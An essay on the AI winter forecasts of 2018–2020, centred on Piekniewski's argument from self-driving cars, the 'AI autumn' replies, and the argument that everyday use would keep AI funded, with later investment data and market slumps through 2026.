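# How AI researchers answered the AI winter forecasts of 2018–2020

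## The winter forecasts and the step from cars to the whole field

An AI winter is a period in which funding for artificial intelligence (AI) and interest in it collapse after disappointed expectations. Between 2018 and 2020 several critics thought another one was coming, and their main evidence was the self-driving car. Tesla, Google, General Motors and Ford had named dates between 2018 and 2021 for full autonomy, but the cars were not ready. The cars depended on deep learning, the technique behind most of the decade's progress in AI. The critics reasoned that a technique that failed on the road would disappoint elsewhere too, and that funding would then disappear. Deep learning researchers, their employers and some journalists responded at the time. The collapse never came, so the people who said it wouldn't were right, but it is harder to judge whether they were right for the reasons they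 gave.

### Deep learning, labels and benchmarks

Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers to find patterns in data, instead of writing the rules by hand. A network has input units that stand for things like pixels or words, several layers of hidden units, and output units that stand for the possible answers, with adjustable connections between them. The psychologist Gary Marcus uses the example of handwritten digits in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018). The network receives images, each labeled with the right digit, and an algorithm called back-propagation works out how to adjust the connections so that the output moves closer to the label. After enough rounds, the network can usually read digits in images it has never seen.

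In 2018 most deep learning was supervised learning, which means training on examples that people have labelled with the right answer. Researchers compared their systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. ImageNet, a test of recognising objects in photographs, was the benchmark that made deep learning famous. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a network called AlexNet, which had 60 million adjustable parameters. They trained it on roughly a million labelled pictures in about a thousand categories, and it beat its competitors.

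Marcus's main complaint was about how neural networks handle cases unlike their training examples. He distinguishes interpolation (answering a new case that lies between known ones) from extrapolation (answering a case that lies outside them), and a small experiment of his from 1997 shows the difference. He trained simple networks to return whatever number they received, written in binary, and used only even numbers for training. The networks handled other even numbers, but given 15, they answered 14. The last binary digit of an even number is always 0, so the networks had never been trained to switch on the output unit for that digit. Adding hidden units or layers made no difference. In driving, the nearest equivalent is the edge case, a rare situation that the training data hardly cover.

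### The two earlier winters

Most histories count two AI winters before 2018. They date the first from 1974 to 1980, after the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a damning report on British AI research and American military funders began to scrutinize the field more closely. The historian Thomas Haigh disputes this first winter in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM. Membership of the main professional group for AI nearly tripled between 1973 and 1978, from 1,241 to 3,500, so the field was growing, whatever happened to the elite laboratories. The second winter is undisputed. Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in the same magazine, describes how companies and governments invested heavily in expert systems in the 1980s. These programs store a specialist's knowledge as hand-written rules, and their buyers found that they had to hire more specialists to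 maintain the rules. At the end of 1987 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, dropped its flagship project for an autonomous land vehicle, and public discussion of AI shrank for two decades.

Cars were part of AI winter forecasts from the start. At a 1984 panel, the Yale professor Drew McDermott described a worst case that "some" already called the AI winter, and the first failure he listed was that "autonomous vehicles fail to roll" (Schank, Chandrasekaran et al., 1985).

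### Piekniewski's forecast of May 2018

The AI researcher Filip Piekniewski made the boldest of the new forecasts in a blog post, *AI winter is well on its way* (28 May 2018). By the end of October it had drawn nearly a quarter of a million views, and Bloomberg, Forbes and the BBC had picked it up. Piekniewski granted that everything still looked healthy on the surface. The leading research conference had sold out, and chief executives were still promising driverless cars. But he saw signs of trouble, the most serious of them in driving, where the technology had to work in the real world.

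Piekniewski had three pieces of evidence from the road. The most serious was the death of Elaine Herzberg on 18 March 2018, when an Uber test car in self-driving mode hit her as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. American safety investigators found that the software had classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle, and had changed its prediction of her path each time. Piekniewski thought this damning because a human driver reacts to an obstacle first and works out what it was afterwards, whereas the car spent long seconds classifying it.

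The Uber case is less clear as evidence about deep learning because the car's emergency braking was switched off, so the death could be blamed on a reckless engineering decision rather than on neural networks. But Mary Cummings, a professor at Duke University, told Russell Brandom for his Verge article *Self-driving cars are headed toward an AI roadblock* (2018) that the braking was off because the sensor had raised too many false alarms. If so, unreliable perception was one cause of the bad decision.

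The second piece of evidence concerned Nvidia, the chip company, which had promoted "end-to-end" driving, in which a single network turns camera images directly into driving actions. Companies that test in California report their disengagements, when the automated system gives up control or a human takes it. Piekniewski read the previous year's reports as showing that Nvidia's car could not go ten miles without one. The third piece of evidence concerned Tesla, whose Autopilot could not yet stop at an intersection, recognise a traffic light or get round a roundabout. Tesla also had not made the coast-to-coast drive that Elon Musk had promised. Musk said in February 2018 that the company could have done it only with specialised code for that one route.

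The list was selective, and readers complained that it left out Waymo, Google's sister company and the acknowledged leader. Piekniewski replied in June that Waymo was running cars without safety drivers only in a quiet part of Phoenix, at low speed and under remote monitoring. In October, *AI winter – update* (Piekniewski, 2018) cited press reports that Waymo's cars had trouble merging onto freeways and turning left. This was fair comment on how far away driverless cars were, but weaker evidence that deep learning was the reason, since Brandom had reported that many companies had by then mixed hand-written rules back into their systems.

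Piekniewski had a theory of why deep learning was the reason. A camera image contains far more information than a label or a steering command, so a network can easily find accidental patterns in the image that predict the label but stop working when conditions change. He proposed training a system to predict its entire sensory input along with its next action. This is a form of self-supervised learning, in which a model learns without human labels by predicting hidden or later parts of its own data. So even the harshest of the forecasters was objecting to one way of training networks.

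Piekniewski did not say when the winter would come. He compared it to a stock market crash, which is nearly certain to happen at some point but impossible to date. He didn't know how deep it would be either, only that it was coming, "perhaps sooner rather than later". A week later, *AI winter addendum* (2018) added that hype is a lagging indicator, because existing investors keep up the enthusiasm while they look for a way out. This makes the forecast very hard to disprove, since it has no deadline and a sold-out conference isn't evidence against it. But the reasoning behind it includes claims that one can check.

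### The winter argument in five premises

Piekniewski never set his case out in steps, but the May post and the June follow-up contain five. Together they make up the winter argument:

1. Research progress in deep learning has already slowed.
2. Self-driving cars are failing because of deep learning itself.
3. The same weakness holds in deep learning's other uses.
4. More compute (the amount of calculation that goes into training a model) will not cure the weakness, because compute helps only with vastly more data, and only simulated games can supply data in such quantities.
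5. Investors, disappointed above all in driving, will withdraw from AI.

The first premise had the weakest support. Piekniewski counted the tweets of Andrew Ng, a former Baidu executive and leading AI enthusiast, and found that they fell from 0.80 a day in 2016 to 0.26 a day in early 2018. He also noted that new papers felt "evolutionary", and that Yann LeCun had stopped running Facebook's AI research to become the company's chief AI scientist. He called these signs body language, and they were weak evidence. In an October post he cited better evidence, a tweet from François Chollet, the Google engineer who wrote the deep learning library Keras. Chollet judged that about a hundred times as many people were working on deep learning as in 2014, and that progress was the slowest in five years. This was one insider's impression, but Chollet had little reason to disparage the field. Such judgements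 were still risky. Piekniewski wrote in the same post that AI had not yet solved the video game Montezuma's Revenge, and three days later he had to add a note that OpenAI had solved it.

For the third premise, he cited a few recent papers on image recognition. In one, researchers built a new test set to match a well-known benchmark as closely as they could, and existing systems were substantially less accurate on it. Others showed that shifting or rotating a picture slightly, or changing a single pixel, could make a network misclassify it. These findings were real, but they all concern vision, the part of AI closest to driving, and provide little evidence about language or anything else companies might want to sell.

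The fourth premise rests on Piekniewski's reading of an OpenAI graph of the compute used to train well-known systems. The systems that used the most were game-playing programs such as AlphaGo Zero, which, unlike a car on a public road, can generate their own practice data without limit.

The fifth premise is about money, and Piekniewski held that it didn't depend on whether AI was useful. He wrote in June that what matters is how much people have invested and therefore how much they expect to get back. He thought autonomous vehicles had received the largest share of the investment and were also the application least likely to work. He predicted, without offering data, that each death caused by a self-driving car would halve the number of venture capitalists likely to invest in AI.

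The argument goes from cars to the whole field in two places. Premise 3 is the technical step. If driving fails through a general defect in deep learning, other products will hit the same defect. Premise 5 is the financial step, and it could hold even if premise 3 were false, since frightened investors do not always distinguish between a bad car company and a good translation company. Someone who wants to deny that failing cars will bring down AI has to rebut both premises. Without them, the argument supports only a slump in one industry, and something like that did happen. In October 2022, Oreskovic's *A long, cold winter is here for self-driving cars*, published in Fortune, applied the word "winter" only to self-driving cars and described a sector that had once produced many startups and now seemed to have lost its way.

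### Marcus and the press claimed less

Marcus's paper came out on 2 January 2018, almost five months before Piekniewski's post, and Piekniewski praised it warmly. The two men agree most on premise 3, for which Marcus had much the better case. He listed ten limits of deep learning, among them its need for large amounts of data, its opacity and its inability to tell causes from correlations, and his examples went well beyond vision. In one, Robin Jia and Percy Liang tested sixteen models that answered questions about a passage of text. When they added an irrelevant sentence to the passage, average accuracy fell from 75 per cent to 36 per cent.

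Marcus was more careful about the other premises. He hedged premise 1, writing that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall" and quoting Chollet's opinion that vision and speech had reached diminishing returns. He did not commit himself on premise 2. He told Brandom that driverless cars were like an experiment "where we don't know the answer", because existing methods might be enough if driving mostly meant recognising familiar things and following rules, but might not be if it was full of surprises. On premise 5 he gave a conditional warning that if driverless cars disappointed, the whole field "could be in for a sharp downturn, both in popularity and funding". He also thought that deep learning was "not likely to disappear, nor should it", and wanted to combine it with older methods that manipulate symbols by explicit rules.

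This difference affects how to judge the replies. Continued investment refutes Piekniewski's fifth premise but isn't evidence against Marcus's ten limits. If a network overcame one of those limits, that would count against Marcus, but no one could use it to predict what investors would do next.

Marcus had critics within a day. Synced's *Gary Marcus’ Deep Learning Critique Triggers Backlash* (2018) records that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich answered with ten tweets, and that LeCun backed Dietterich and suggested that Marcus had confused deep learning with supervised learning. The suggestion was a little unfair, since Marcus says outright in the paper that deep learning does not have to be supervised. He doubted that dropping the labels would help much, a prediction LeCun disagreed with.

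Journalists mostly stayed closer to Marcus than to Piekniewski. Brandom's July 2018 article reported that experts were bracing for a "painful recalibration in expectations", and he left open whether driving was the kind of problem deep learning could solve. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Bothersome Bystanders and Self Driving Cars*, agreed with the article that the cars were a long way off and that the AI problems in it were real. He thought cities and people would have to adapt and that this would take decades. He was as gloomy about the cars as Piekniewski was, but he did not forecast a winter for the whole field.

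Eleanor Cummins came closer to taking the step from cars to the whole field. In Popular Science's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence*, from August 2018, she cited Piekniewski and named self-driving cars as the reason scientists feared another winter. Her best evidence was a calculation by Andrew Moore, then dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University. Moore said developers would need to cut interventions by safety drivers by more than 60 per cent every year to launch driverless cars in the early 2020s. Cummins put the actual improvement at 20 per cent in some years and in single digits in others. At 20 per cent a year, it takes about four years to make the progress that Moore's schedule requires in one. This is a strong argument that the cars would be late, but it doesn't explain why or show what would happen to the rest of AI. Cummins also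 acknowledged that recent advances might finally end the cycle of boom and bust.

Others drew milder conclusions from much the same facts. In September 2018, Axios' *A car that's better without a driver* (2018) called deep learning "brittle" but still saw real autonomy "within sight". Karen Hao's *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next* (2019), in MIT Technology Review, suggested that the era of deep learning might end, which would have meant another technique replacing it rather than a collapse of AI. The BBC's *Researchers: Are we on the cusp of an ‘AI winter’?* (2020) asked researchers about the mood that January. One spoke of a "general feeling of plateau", while several others thought "winter" was the wrong word for it.

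### Three meanings of "winter"

People were not all forecasting the same thing. In March 2020 AIhub (2020), a site on which AI researchers write for the public, published a conversation among seven experts about whether a winter was coming. Oskar von Stryk, a roboticist at the Technical University of Darmstadt, said the word could mean that overheated expectations cool down, that funding falls, or that research stops making progress. Steve Hanson of Rutgers University answered that people usually mean the loss of funding, when money "dries up in all directions".

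The three kinds of winter don't always occur together. Haigh writes that in the 1970s, funders turned against some of the most prominent laboratories while the number of people in AI kept growing. In a later column, *Between the Booms*, he argues that the loss of faith in the dominant methods during the long slump after the 1980s made room for new ideas, so a winter in funding may even have helped research. Chollet's tweet describes the reverse, a field with a hundred times as many people and slower progress. Brandom's "recalibration" is a winter only in the first sense, and a well-funded, productive field could go through it without much harm.

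A reply could therefore be right about one kind of winter and wrong about another. If a researcher in 2018 pointed to a run of impressive new results, that would be evidence about whether research had stalled. It wouldn't show that investors would be patient, because they were waiting for cars and the results might be in translation. If an executive pointed to the profits that deep learning already earned for Google and Facebook, those profits might sustain funding for years even if research made no progress. Piekniewski himself mixed the two meanings. His first four premises are about research and his fifth is about funding, but he used "winter" for the outcome of all of them.

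The forecast that no winter would come is also not much of a test, because two people could have made it for different reasons. One might have thought that companies were already earning money from AI, which denies premise 5, and the other that researchers were about to find a better way of training networks, which denies premise 3. The forecast could come true with only one of them being right about the reason. So we should ask which premise each reply denies, and by what mechanism.

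## "AI autumn": a forecast of cooling without collapse

One reply was that most of the argument for an AI winter was right, but that the result would be an "AI autumn" instead. In 2020, people used the phrase to mean a period in which enthusiasm for AI and progress in it cool but funding does not collapse. Research slows, companies buy more carefully, and the grander predictions go out of fashion.

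A forecast of an AI autumn predicts that research will slow without the collapse in funding that a winter would bring, so the two forecasts are easy to tell apart in principle. An autumn also differs from an ordinary drop in hype, which can happen because expectations were unrealistic, even if research continues as fast as before.

Nobody seems to have written this definition down at the time. The term reached the public through a remark in a news article, and readers have to infer its meaning from what others in the discussion were saying.

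### The BBC's interviews of January 2020

On 12 January 2020 the BBC published an article in which Sam Shead asked whether AI was on the cusp of a winter. Shead had comments from eleven people, one of them anonymous, and concluded that the hype might be about to cool.

The term "AI autumn" came from Noel Sharkey, a professor of AI and robotics at Sheffield University, who told the BBC that he liked it. Shead wrote that several others agreed, but did not name them or quote Sharkey's reasons. The closest thing to a reason is his report that "some researchers" thought "winter" was the wrong word because companies were investing billions and more breakthroughs were probably on the way. Expecting more breakthroughs fits poorly with a forecast of slower progress.

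Katja Hofmann, a principal researcher at Microsoft Research in Cambridge, had "the sense that AI is transitioning to a new phase", which is too vague to support any particular forecast. Verena Rieser, a professor in conversational AI at Heriot-Watt University, was more definite. She described a "general feeling of plateau", and Gary Marcus agreed that current techniques "can only carry us so far". Rieser's remark is about the closest the article comes to evidence for premise 1 of the winter argument, that research has already slowed, but it only reports a feeling. That feeling would soon look most mistaken in her own field, conversational AI, where ChatGPT appeared less than three years later.

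Edward Grefenstette, who had moved from DeepMind to Facebook's AI laboratory, gave a technical reason for caution. The advances of the 2010s had come from increasing the scale of data and computation, an approach he thought was "not appropriate or scalable for every problem". To get more complex behaviour, researchers would have to "do better with less data". This is a weaker version of Piekniewski's fourth premise, that more compute won't fix deep learning's weakness, and it came from a researcher at a leading laboratory. But Grefenstette said only that scale would not work for every problem, and he also thought the field had come a very long way.

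Two of the people Shead quoted were more optimistic. Neil Lawrence, who had recently left Amazon for a Cambridge professorship funded by DeepMind, thought the industry was still in its "wonder years". Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's vice president of research, disagreed more firmly, saying that "we're only just scratching the surface of what might be possible". He expected renewed efforts in the 2020s to make AI systems more general, partly by building on methods that had already worked.

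Kavukcuoglu's comment came closest of any in the article to what happened, but readers in 2020 had good reason to discount it. He had an obvious interest in making it, as Google had paid around £400m for DeepMind in 2014, attracted by its ambition to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), machines as capable as humans in all areas. In the same article, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, said that certain companies with an interest in overhyping AI had done so during the 2010s.

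Self-driving cars hardly figure in the BBC's forecast of an AI autumn. Shead even listed driving among the complex tasks that machines had learned to master, along with Go and identifying animals. By his account, people had stopped taking AGI seriously. The BBC's case for a plateau therefore didn't depend on self-driving cars, and better progress with them would not have refuted it.

The word "autumn" did not make clear what people were forecasting. The Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi (2020), in *AI and Its New Winter*, cited the BBC article in a footnote and predicted a winter, but he meant a stage at which business and the media "temper their sci-fi speculations" and investments "become more discerning". That is at least as mild as Sharkey's autumn, and it doesn't require research to slow. Bill Bennett, a New Zealand technology journalist, thought that calling the new phase a winter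 was just more hype. He added that the word would give companies a "useful fig leaf" if progress slowed and they had to explain themselves to investors.

### The Economist's report of June 2020

The Economist set out the forecast most fully five months later, in a Technology Quarterly on the limits of AI published with its 13 June issue. *An understanding of AI's limitations is starting to sink in*, by Tim Cross, opened the report with a prediction from the consultancy PwC that AI would add $16trn to the world economy by 2030, more than China's output in 2018. Cross then gave reasons to doubt it. Managers were finding AI hard to put into practice. MMC, a venture capital fund, had found that 40 per cent of the European AI startups it surveyed did not seem to use any AI. Geoffrey Hinton had said in 2016 that medical schools should stop training radiologists, but four years later the world was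 still short of them.

Cross thought some of the trouble was practical. Data were often missing or misleading, computing power was expensive, and large organisations always take time to absorb a new technology, as they had with electricity. He said these problems slowed adoption but did not necessarily reduce what AI could eventually do.

He also saw deeper problems with the algorithms. They recognised patterns very well but struggled with reasoning and common sense, and could go badly wrong when they met unexpected input. "Without another breakthrough", he wrote, these weaknesses put fundamental limits on the technology. Self-driving cars might never arrive. Chatbots and other language systems produced "a shallow appearance of understanding, without the reality", which would limit their usefulness. Cross concluded that "an autumnal breeze" was picking up, but that another full-blown winter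 was unlikely because so many people already used the technology.

The report's closing article took the same view. According to Irving Wladawsky-Berger, a former IBM executive who summarised the issue on his blog, it compared the likely slump to the one in the IT industry in the early 2000s, after the dot-com bubble burst. That industry began advancing again a few years later. The article also predicted that people would limit the use of AI themselves, because they would be reluctant to trust a powerful but fragile technology with important decisions.

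Readers took up the label quickly. The law firm Reed Smith headed its note on the report *AI autumn is coming* and suggested that the pause might give policy-makers more time to get the basics of regulation right. In the newsletter Tech Brew, *Despite Tech Challenges, AI Is Not Experiencing a "Winter" in 2020* (2020) accepted that advances might be slowing but pointed out that investors were still making deals, such as Volkswagen's $2.6 billion investment in Argo AI. This was an odd example, because Argo was a self-driving car company and Piekniewski expected funding for self-driving cars to disappear.

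### Why slower research might leave the money in place

Autumn accepts premise 1 of the winter argument and denies only premise 5, that disappointed investors will withdraw from AI. Cross in fact conceded more than he had to. He blamed the delays to self-driving cars partly on the algorithms, which is premise 2, and he found much the same weakness in language systems, which is premise 3. Neither he nor Shead set out how someone can grant all this and still expect the funding to survive, but the reasoning seems to go as follows:

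1. Current methods are close to their limits, so progress will slow.
2. In the earlier winters, funders had paid mostly for promises. When the promises failed, they had little reason to go on paying.
3. This time AI already does useful work in search engines, voice assistants and fraud detection, and it would go on doing so even if it never improved.
4. Disappointment will therefore lower expectations without removing the reason to pay.

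The argument depends on the third step. The BBC's version, that companies were investing billions, is much weaker, because the size of an investment can't be the reason investors will stay calm about it. Piekniewski had also noticed the billions, and he thought they made a crash more likely, because people who invest more expect more back.

Wide use is a better reason, and the computer scientist Henry Kautz relied on it too in a lecture that February. But it had failed to prevent a winter before. Jeremy Kahn (2025), in *Is an 'AI winter' coming?*, recalls that at the height of the expert systems boom, nearly two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies said they had deployed the programs. By 1985 American corporations were spending more than $1 billion on them. Companies gave them up anyway, because the rules were expensive to maintain and broke down in unusual cases. So the argument works only if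 AI is also worth more than it costs. Cross had a fair case that it was, at least for the internet giants, but he didn't make the comparison.

The dot-com analogy also makes it hard to tell autumn from winter. An industry that repeated the slump of the early 2000s would lose a lot of investment for a while, as well as enthusiasm. If that counts as autumn, the two differ only in how far funding falls and for how long, and nobody said where the line was. Steve Hanson came closest in the AIhub conversation of March 2020, where he called a drying up of government money "a serious bio-marker" of a winter. That would have been a good test in the 1970s, but by 2025, as Kahn points out, almost all of the money behind the boom was private.

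### Funding, expectations and progress after 2020

Autumn's forecast about funding held up. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) adds up private investment, mergers and acquisitions, minority stakes and public offerings to estimate how much went into AI companies worldwide:

| | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate investment in AI (US$ billion) | 103 | 222 | 361 | 253 | 201 | 253 | 582 |

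Investment more than doubled in the year of the forecast. It then fell by 44 per cent between 2021 and 2023, which looks like the kind of slump The Economist had in mind, but even at its lowest it was almost twice the 2019 level. The fall also came during rapid progress in research, which does not fit an AI autumn. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, while investment was falling.

Expectations are harder to measure. They had probably cooled a little by mid-2020, and the BBC and Economist articles are some evidence of that. Svetlana Sicular of the research firm Gartner told Cross that 2020 could be the year AI started down the slope of her firm's "hype cycle", a chart of how enthusiasm for a new technology rises and falls. If so, enthusiasm soon recovered, and by September 2025 Kahn was writing that the hype had "never been greater".

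The forecast was wrong about progress. On 28 May 2020, sixteen days before the date on The Economist's issue, OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, a language model that could take on new tasks after seeing a few examples. Cross had named language systems as an area where the statistical approach would limit usefulness, but in 2025 Kahn put ChatGPT's audience at about 700 million people a week.

It would be unfair to make much of the sixteen days, because a seven-article report takes a long time to prepare and few people understood what GPT-3 meant in its first two weeks. But the models leading up to it were public, and people who knew them well drew the same conclusion as Cross. Tom Bewley, then a PhD student at the University of Bristol, discussed them early that year in *Forget Summer and Winter. AI progress is more like a boat trip*. He mentioned Google's Meena chatbot, which reportedly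 took $1.4 million of computing time to train, and Microsoft's Turing-NLG, which was twice the size of any earlier system. He compared them with a mistake that Marcus had drawn out of GPT-2, the forerunner of GPT-3, which put the total at five when one trophy was added to two on a table. Bewley had the right evidence, but he took the persistence of such mistakes in spite of the models' rapid growth as a sign that deep learning might be reaching the point of diminishing returns.

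Bewley's main point has held up better. He disliked seasonal metaphors because real progress is largely "independent of glamour or external excitement". Talk of summers and winters encourages people to assume that enthusiasm, money and discovery rise and fall together. He suggested the image of a boat in fog instead. The people aboard feel the speed in a narrow channel, where the banks rush past, but can't tell how fast the water is moving on a wide stretch. On this view, a feeling of plateau like the one Rieser reported is poor evidence that progress has slowed.

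One reasonable defence of The Economist is that much of its report was about business. The practical obstacles Cross described were real and lasted for years. In 2025 Kahn still found that companies thought AI complicated and expensive to deploy, and that the systems were unreliable in cases their training data had hardly covered. According to Stanford HAI, 88 per cent of surveyed organisations used AI in 2025, but in almost every business function the share using AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, was still in single digits. Cross was right at least that adoption would take longer than the consultants promised.

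The defence doesn't cover what Cross wrote about the algorithms. His caveat, "without another breakthrough", protects him only if GPT-3 was a breakthrough, and GPT-3 was for the most part a much larger version of GPT-2. If making an existing system bigger counts as a breakthrough, the limits were less fundamental than he believed.

### The word comes back in 2025

Talk of an AI winter returned in the summer of 2025. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that some AI startups were grossly overvalued, and a study from MIT concluded that 95 per cent of companies' AI pilot projects failed. The Telegraph declared that the next winter was coming. Kahn was more cautious and saw "a few autumnal signs". A month later, Sharon Goldman (2025) called it a cold snap in her Fortune article *We're not in an 'AI winter'*.

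In *The end of the winters*, the blogger Carlos Fenollosa (2025) wrote, "I'd like to coin a new term: the AI autumn", apparently unaware that Sharkey and The Economist had used the term five years earlier. He thought that AI companies were overvalued and that the bubble might burst. But he expected existing models to stay useful for decades even if they never improved, and the data centres to remain, as the railways had after the American railway bubble. If capital dried up, he thought researchers would turn to smaller models and more efficient designs, which he suspected might be better for the field.

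This is close to the opposite of the 2020 forecast, in which funding would hold while research slowed. In Fenollosa's version, research continues even if funding dries up. The two forecasts share only the belief that AI is too useful to abandon, which had a much stronger basis in 2025, when hundreds of millions of people were using chatbots by choice. Investment in 2025 as a whole was more than double that of 2024, so the signs that year did not lead to an autumn of either kind.

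### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

The next scare was more serious. On 5 November 2026 the S&P 500 fell by 4.4 per cent and the Nasdaq entered a correction, a drop of at least 10 per cent from a recent peak. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, linked the fall to the American midterm elections, in which voters had backed limits on data centres. Reuters, in *Tech-stock rout accelerates retreat from the AI trade* (2026), called the day "the latest autumn reckoning" for the sector. On 20 November shares in the chip maker Nvidia lost about 10 per cent, and the German finance site finanzen.net, in *Nasdaq 100* (2026), reported that the chip sell-off had wiped out the Nasdaq 100's gain for the year. Chip shares fell by more than 10 per cent in both October and November, their first two such months in a row since 2008, according to Ehsan (2026) in *Chip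 Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*. They fell another 6.4 per cent on 4 December, as Ehsan reported in *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%* (2026).

The forecasters of 2020 had expected research to cool while investors stayed, but in the autumn of 2026 investors were selling and research was moving faster than ever. Four days after the Nasdaq 100 lost its gain for the year, AIhub carried an article on a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge had produced with the aid of an AI model.

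EconoTimes' *AI Revenue Questions Accompany Nearly 2% Nasdaq Composite Drop* (2026) attributed the fall of 4 December to doubts that AI companies could earn enough to cover their infrastructure commitments. Piekniewski deserves some credit, because his case for a crash had also rested on doubts about returns, and the people who forecast an autumn had no real answer to it. But he was wrong about the timing, and self-driving cars were not the reason investors were selling in 2026.

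Voters' role would also have surprised some people in 2020. In the AIhub conversation that March, Sabine Hauert of the University of Bristol asked whether regulation and public resistance might cause a winter even if the technology was fine. Hanson doubted it and expected any backlash to start in the corporate world, with a product that failed dramatically.

An AI winter requires spending on data centres and researchers to collapse, and companies can keep up that spending even while shares lose a fifth of their value. Wells Stringham's *Investor skepticism won't end the AI era. It will fix it* (2026) cites Bank of America's November survey of fund managers, in which a record net 38 per cent said that companies were overinvesting in AI. In the same survey, 52 per cent expected at least one of the biggest providers of AI infrastructure to announce spending cuts within six months.

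## The reply that AI was already in everyday use

The most common reply to the winter forecasts was that AI was already too useful to abandon. The forecast of an AI autumn also rested on this claim, but many people made it without conceding that research was slowing. Geoffrey Hinton gave the best-known version in December 2018, when he told Wired that there would be no AI winter "because it drives your cellphone". He said that AI was now part of everyday life, unlike during the earlier winters.

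Spelled out, the reply goes like this:

1. Earlier winters came when AI was not useful.
2. AI is now part of products that earn money.
3. Companies go on paying for what earns them money.
4. Funding for AI will therefore last, even if self-driving cars fail.

This reply contradicts only premise 5 of the winter argument, that disappointed investors will withdraw. Someone could accept that research has slowed and that deep learning is the reason self-driving cars don't work, and still doubt that Google will remove speech recognition from its phones. The reply was easy to give because it required no prediction about research and people could see the evidence on their own phones.

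### The interviews in *Architects of Intelligence*

Between February and August 2018, the futurist Martin Ford interviewed 23 AI researchers and entrepreneurs for his book *Architects of Intelligence* (Packt, 2018). Piekniewski's first posts appeared midway through that period, and Ford asked several of the interviewees whether hype might lead to an AI winter. The interviewees could revise their words before publication, so the book gives their considered answers.

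Hinton told Ford that hype means making big promises and not living up to them. He argued that deep learning couldn't all be hype, because it already recognised speech on phones, identified things in photos and translated text for Google. He conceded that the $19.9 trillion figure he had seen in an advertisement for the industry might be hype, but said a multi-billion-dollar industry clearly wasn't, because people had put billions into it and "it's worked for them".

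This reply did not address Piekniewski's concern, because he agreed that speech recognition worked. He was worried about the promises that companies had not kept, and companies can keep several promises while their investors still wait for a much larger one.

Yann LeCun was less reassuring. He hoped for "some convincing breakthrough before the people funding all this research get tired", as funders had in previous decades. Ford suggested that deep learning was too central to Google, Facebook, Amazon and Tencent for investment to fall off dramatically. LeCun agreed that he didn't expect a winter like the earlier ones, because the applications were bringing in "real revenue". But everyday use doesn't protect investment that rests on hopes, and LeCun immediately added that a huge amount still did, such as the hope of having working self-driving cars within five years.

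LeCun was blunter about deep learning's success a year later. In June 2019, Communications of the ACM published an interview with him, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, shortly after the three won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. LeCun said that if you took deep learning out of Google or Facebook, "both companies crumble; they are completely built around it". Hinton said the question he wished people would stop asking was "Is this just a bubble?"

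Andrew Ng, who had led AI groups at Google and Baidu, gave Ford the fullest version of the reply. He thought the earlier winters had come because the technologies "were really not that useful". This time, he said, more people were working on deep learning projects than six months before, revenue was growing very strongly, and investment rested on results rather than "hopes and dreams". He compared deep learning to electricity, which is also limited but valuable, and said that companies were far from finished finding uses for it.

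Ng's version is better than Hinton's because it explains how revenue could rise even if research stalled. A method that works in web search can still spread to factories and hospitals. Ford didn't ask Jeff Dean, the head of AI at Google, about winters, but Dean guessed that between 10,000 and 20,000 organisations were using machine learning productively, and that perhaps 10 million had data they could use it on. He admitted that he was making up the first number. If it was roughly right, at most one in 500 of the organisations that could have used machine learning was doing so, and "everyday use" in 2018 meant that many people used the products of a few companies.

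The best-known people who made this reply worked for companies that sold AI or depended on it. Hinton was a vice president at Google and LeCun at Facebook. Ng ran Landing AI, which helped other companies adopt the technology, and AI Fund, which built startups around it. Ford noted that seven of his 23 interviewees had worked for Google or its parent company, Alphabet. Hinton, LeCun and Ng had an obvious motive for saying that the money was safe, but they were also better placed than Piekniewski to know whether deep learning earned anything. None of the three gave a figure more specific than Hinton's "multi-billion". LeCun and Ng both volunteered points against their own side, which suggests that they were not only promoting their businesses.

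### Milder versions in 2019 and 2020

The Batch, the newsletter of Ng's online school deeplearning.ai, published a set of AI horror stories for Halloween 2019. One of them, *AI Winter Sets In*, took the fear seriously. Venture funds had put $9.3 billion into AI startups in 2018, over 70 per cent more than the year before. The story warned that press coverage could turn against AI if the big AI companies' earnings fell badly short, and that the troubles of autonomous driving "could become indictments of the entire field". Its writers did not expect this to happen.

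The article gave two main reasons for calm. AI was earning significant revenue, which made continued investment sustainable, and AI research was "less reliant than ever on government and institutional funding". The second reason adds to Hinton's argument, because governments had made the most famous cuts of the 1970s. The article also mentioned that leaders in the field were well aware of deep learning's shortcomings. This is reassuring about their honesty, but it does not show that they could fix those shortcomings.

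The academics were more careful. In the AIhub conversation of March 2020, Michael Littman of Brown University said he had been more worried before. He thought large-scale use "protects against the worst possible outcomes of an AI winter", which still left room for a mild one. Steve Hanson thought the 1980s had been different because there was too little data, the networks were "ridiculously small" and the problems were "more like hobbies". Carles Sierra, of Spain's national research council, took Europe's plans to regulate AI as a sign that it was here to stay, reasoning that nobody regulates irrelevant things. Sabine Hauert remarked that the group was probably "a biased crowd".

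Henry Kautz had given the most unusual version a month earlier, in a lecture at the annual meeting of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in New York. In *The Third AI Summer*, Kautz (2020) divided the field's history into three summers. Optimism about general problem solving, the idea that one method could handle any problem, drove the first. Knowledge engineering, the building of expert systems, drove the second, and machine learning drove the third. He attributed the end of the first two to hype in the marketplace and "an overly narrow scientific focus".

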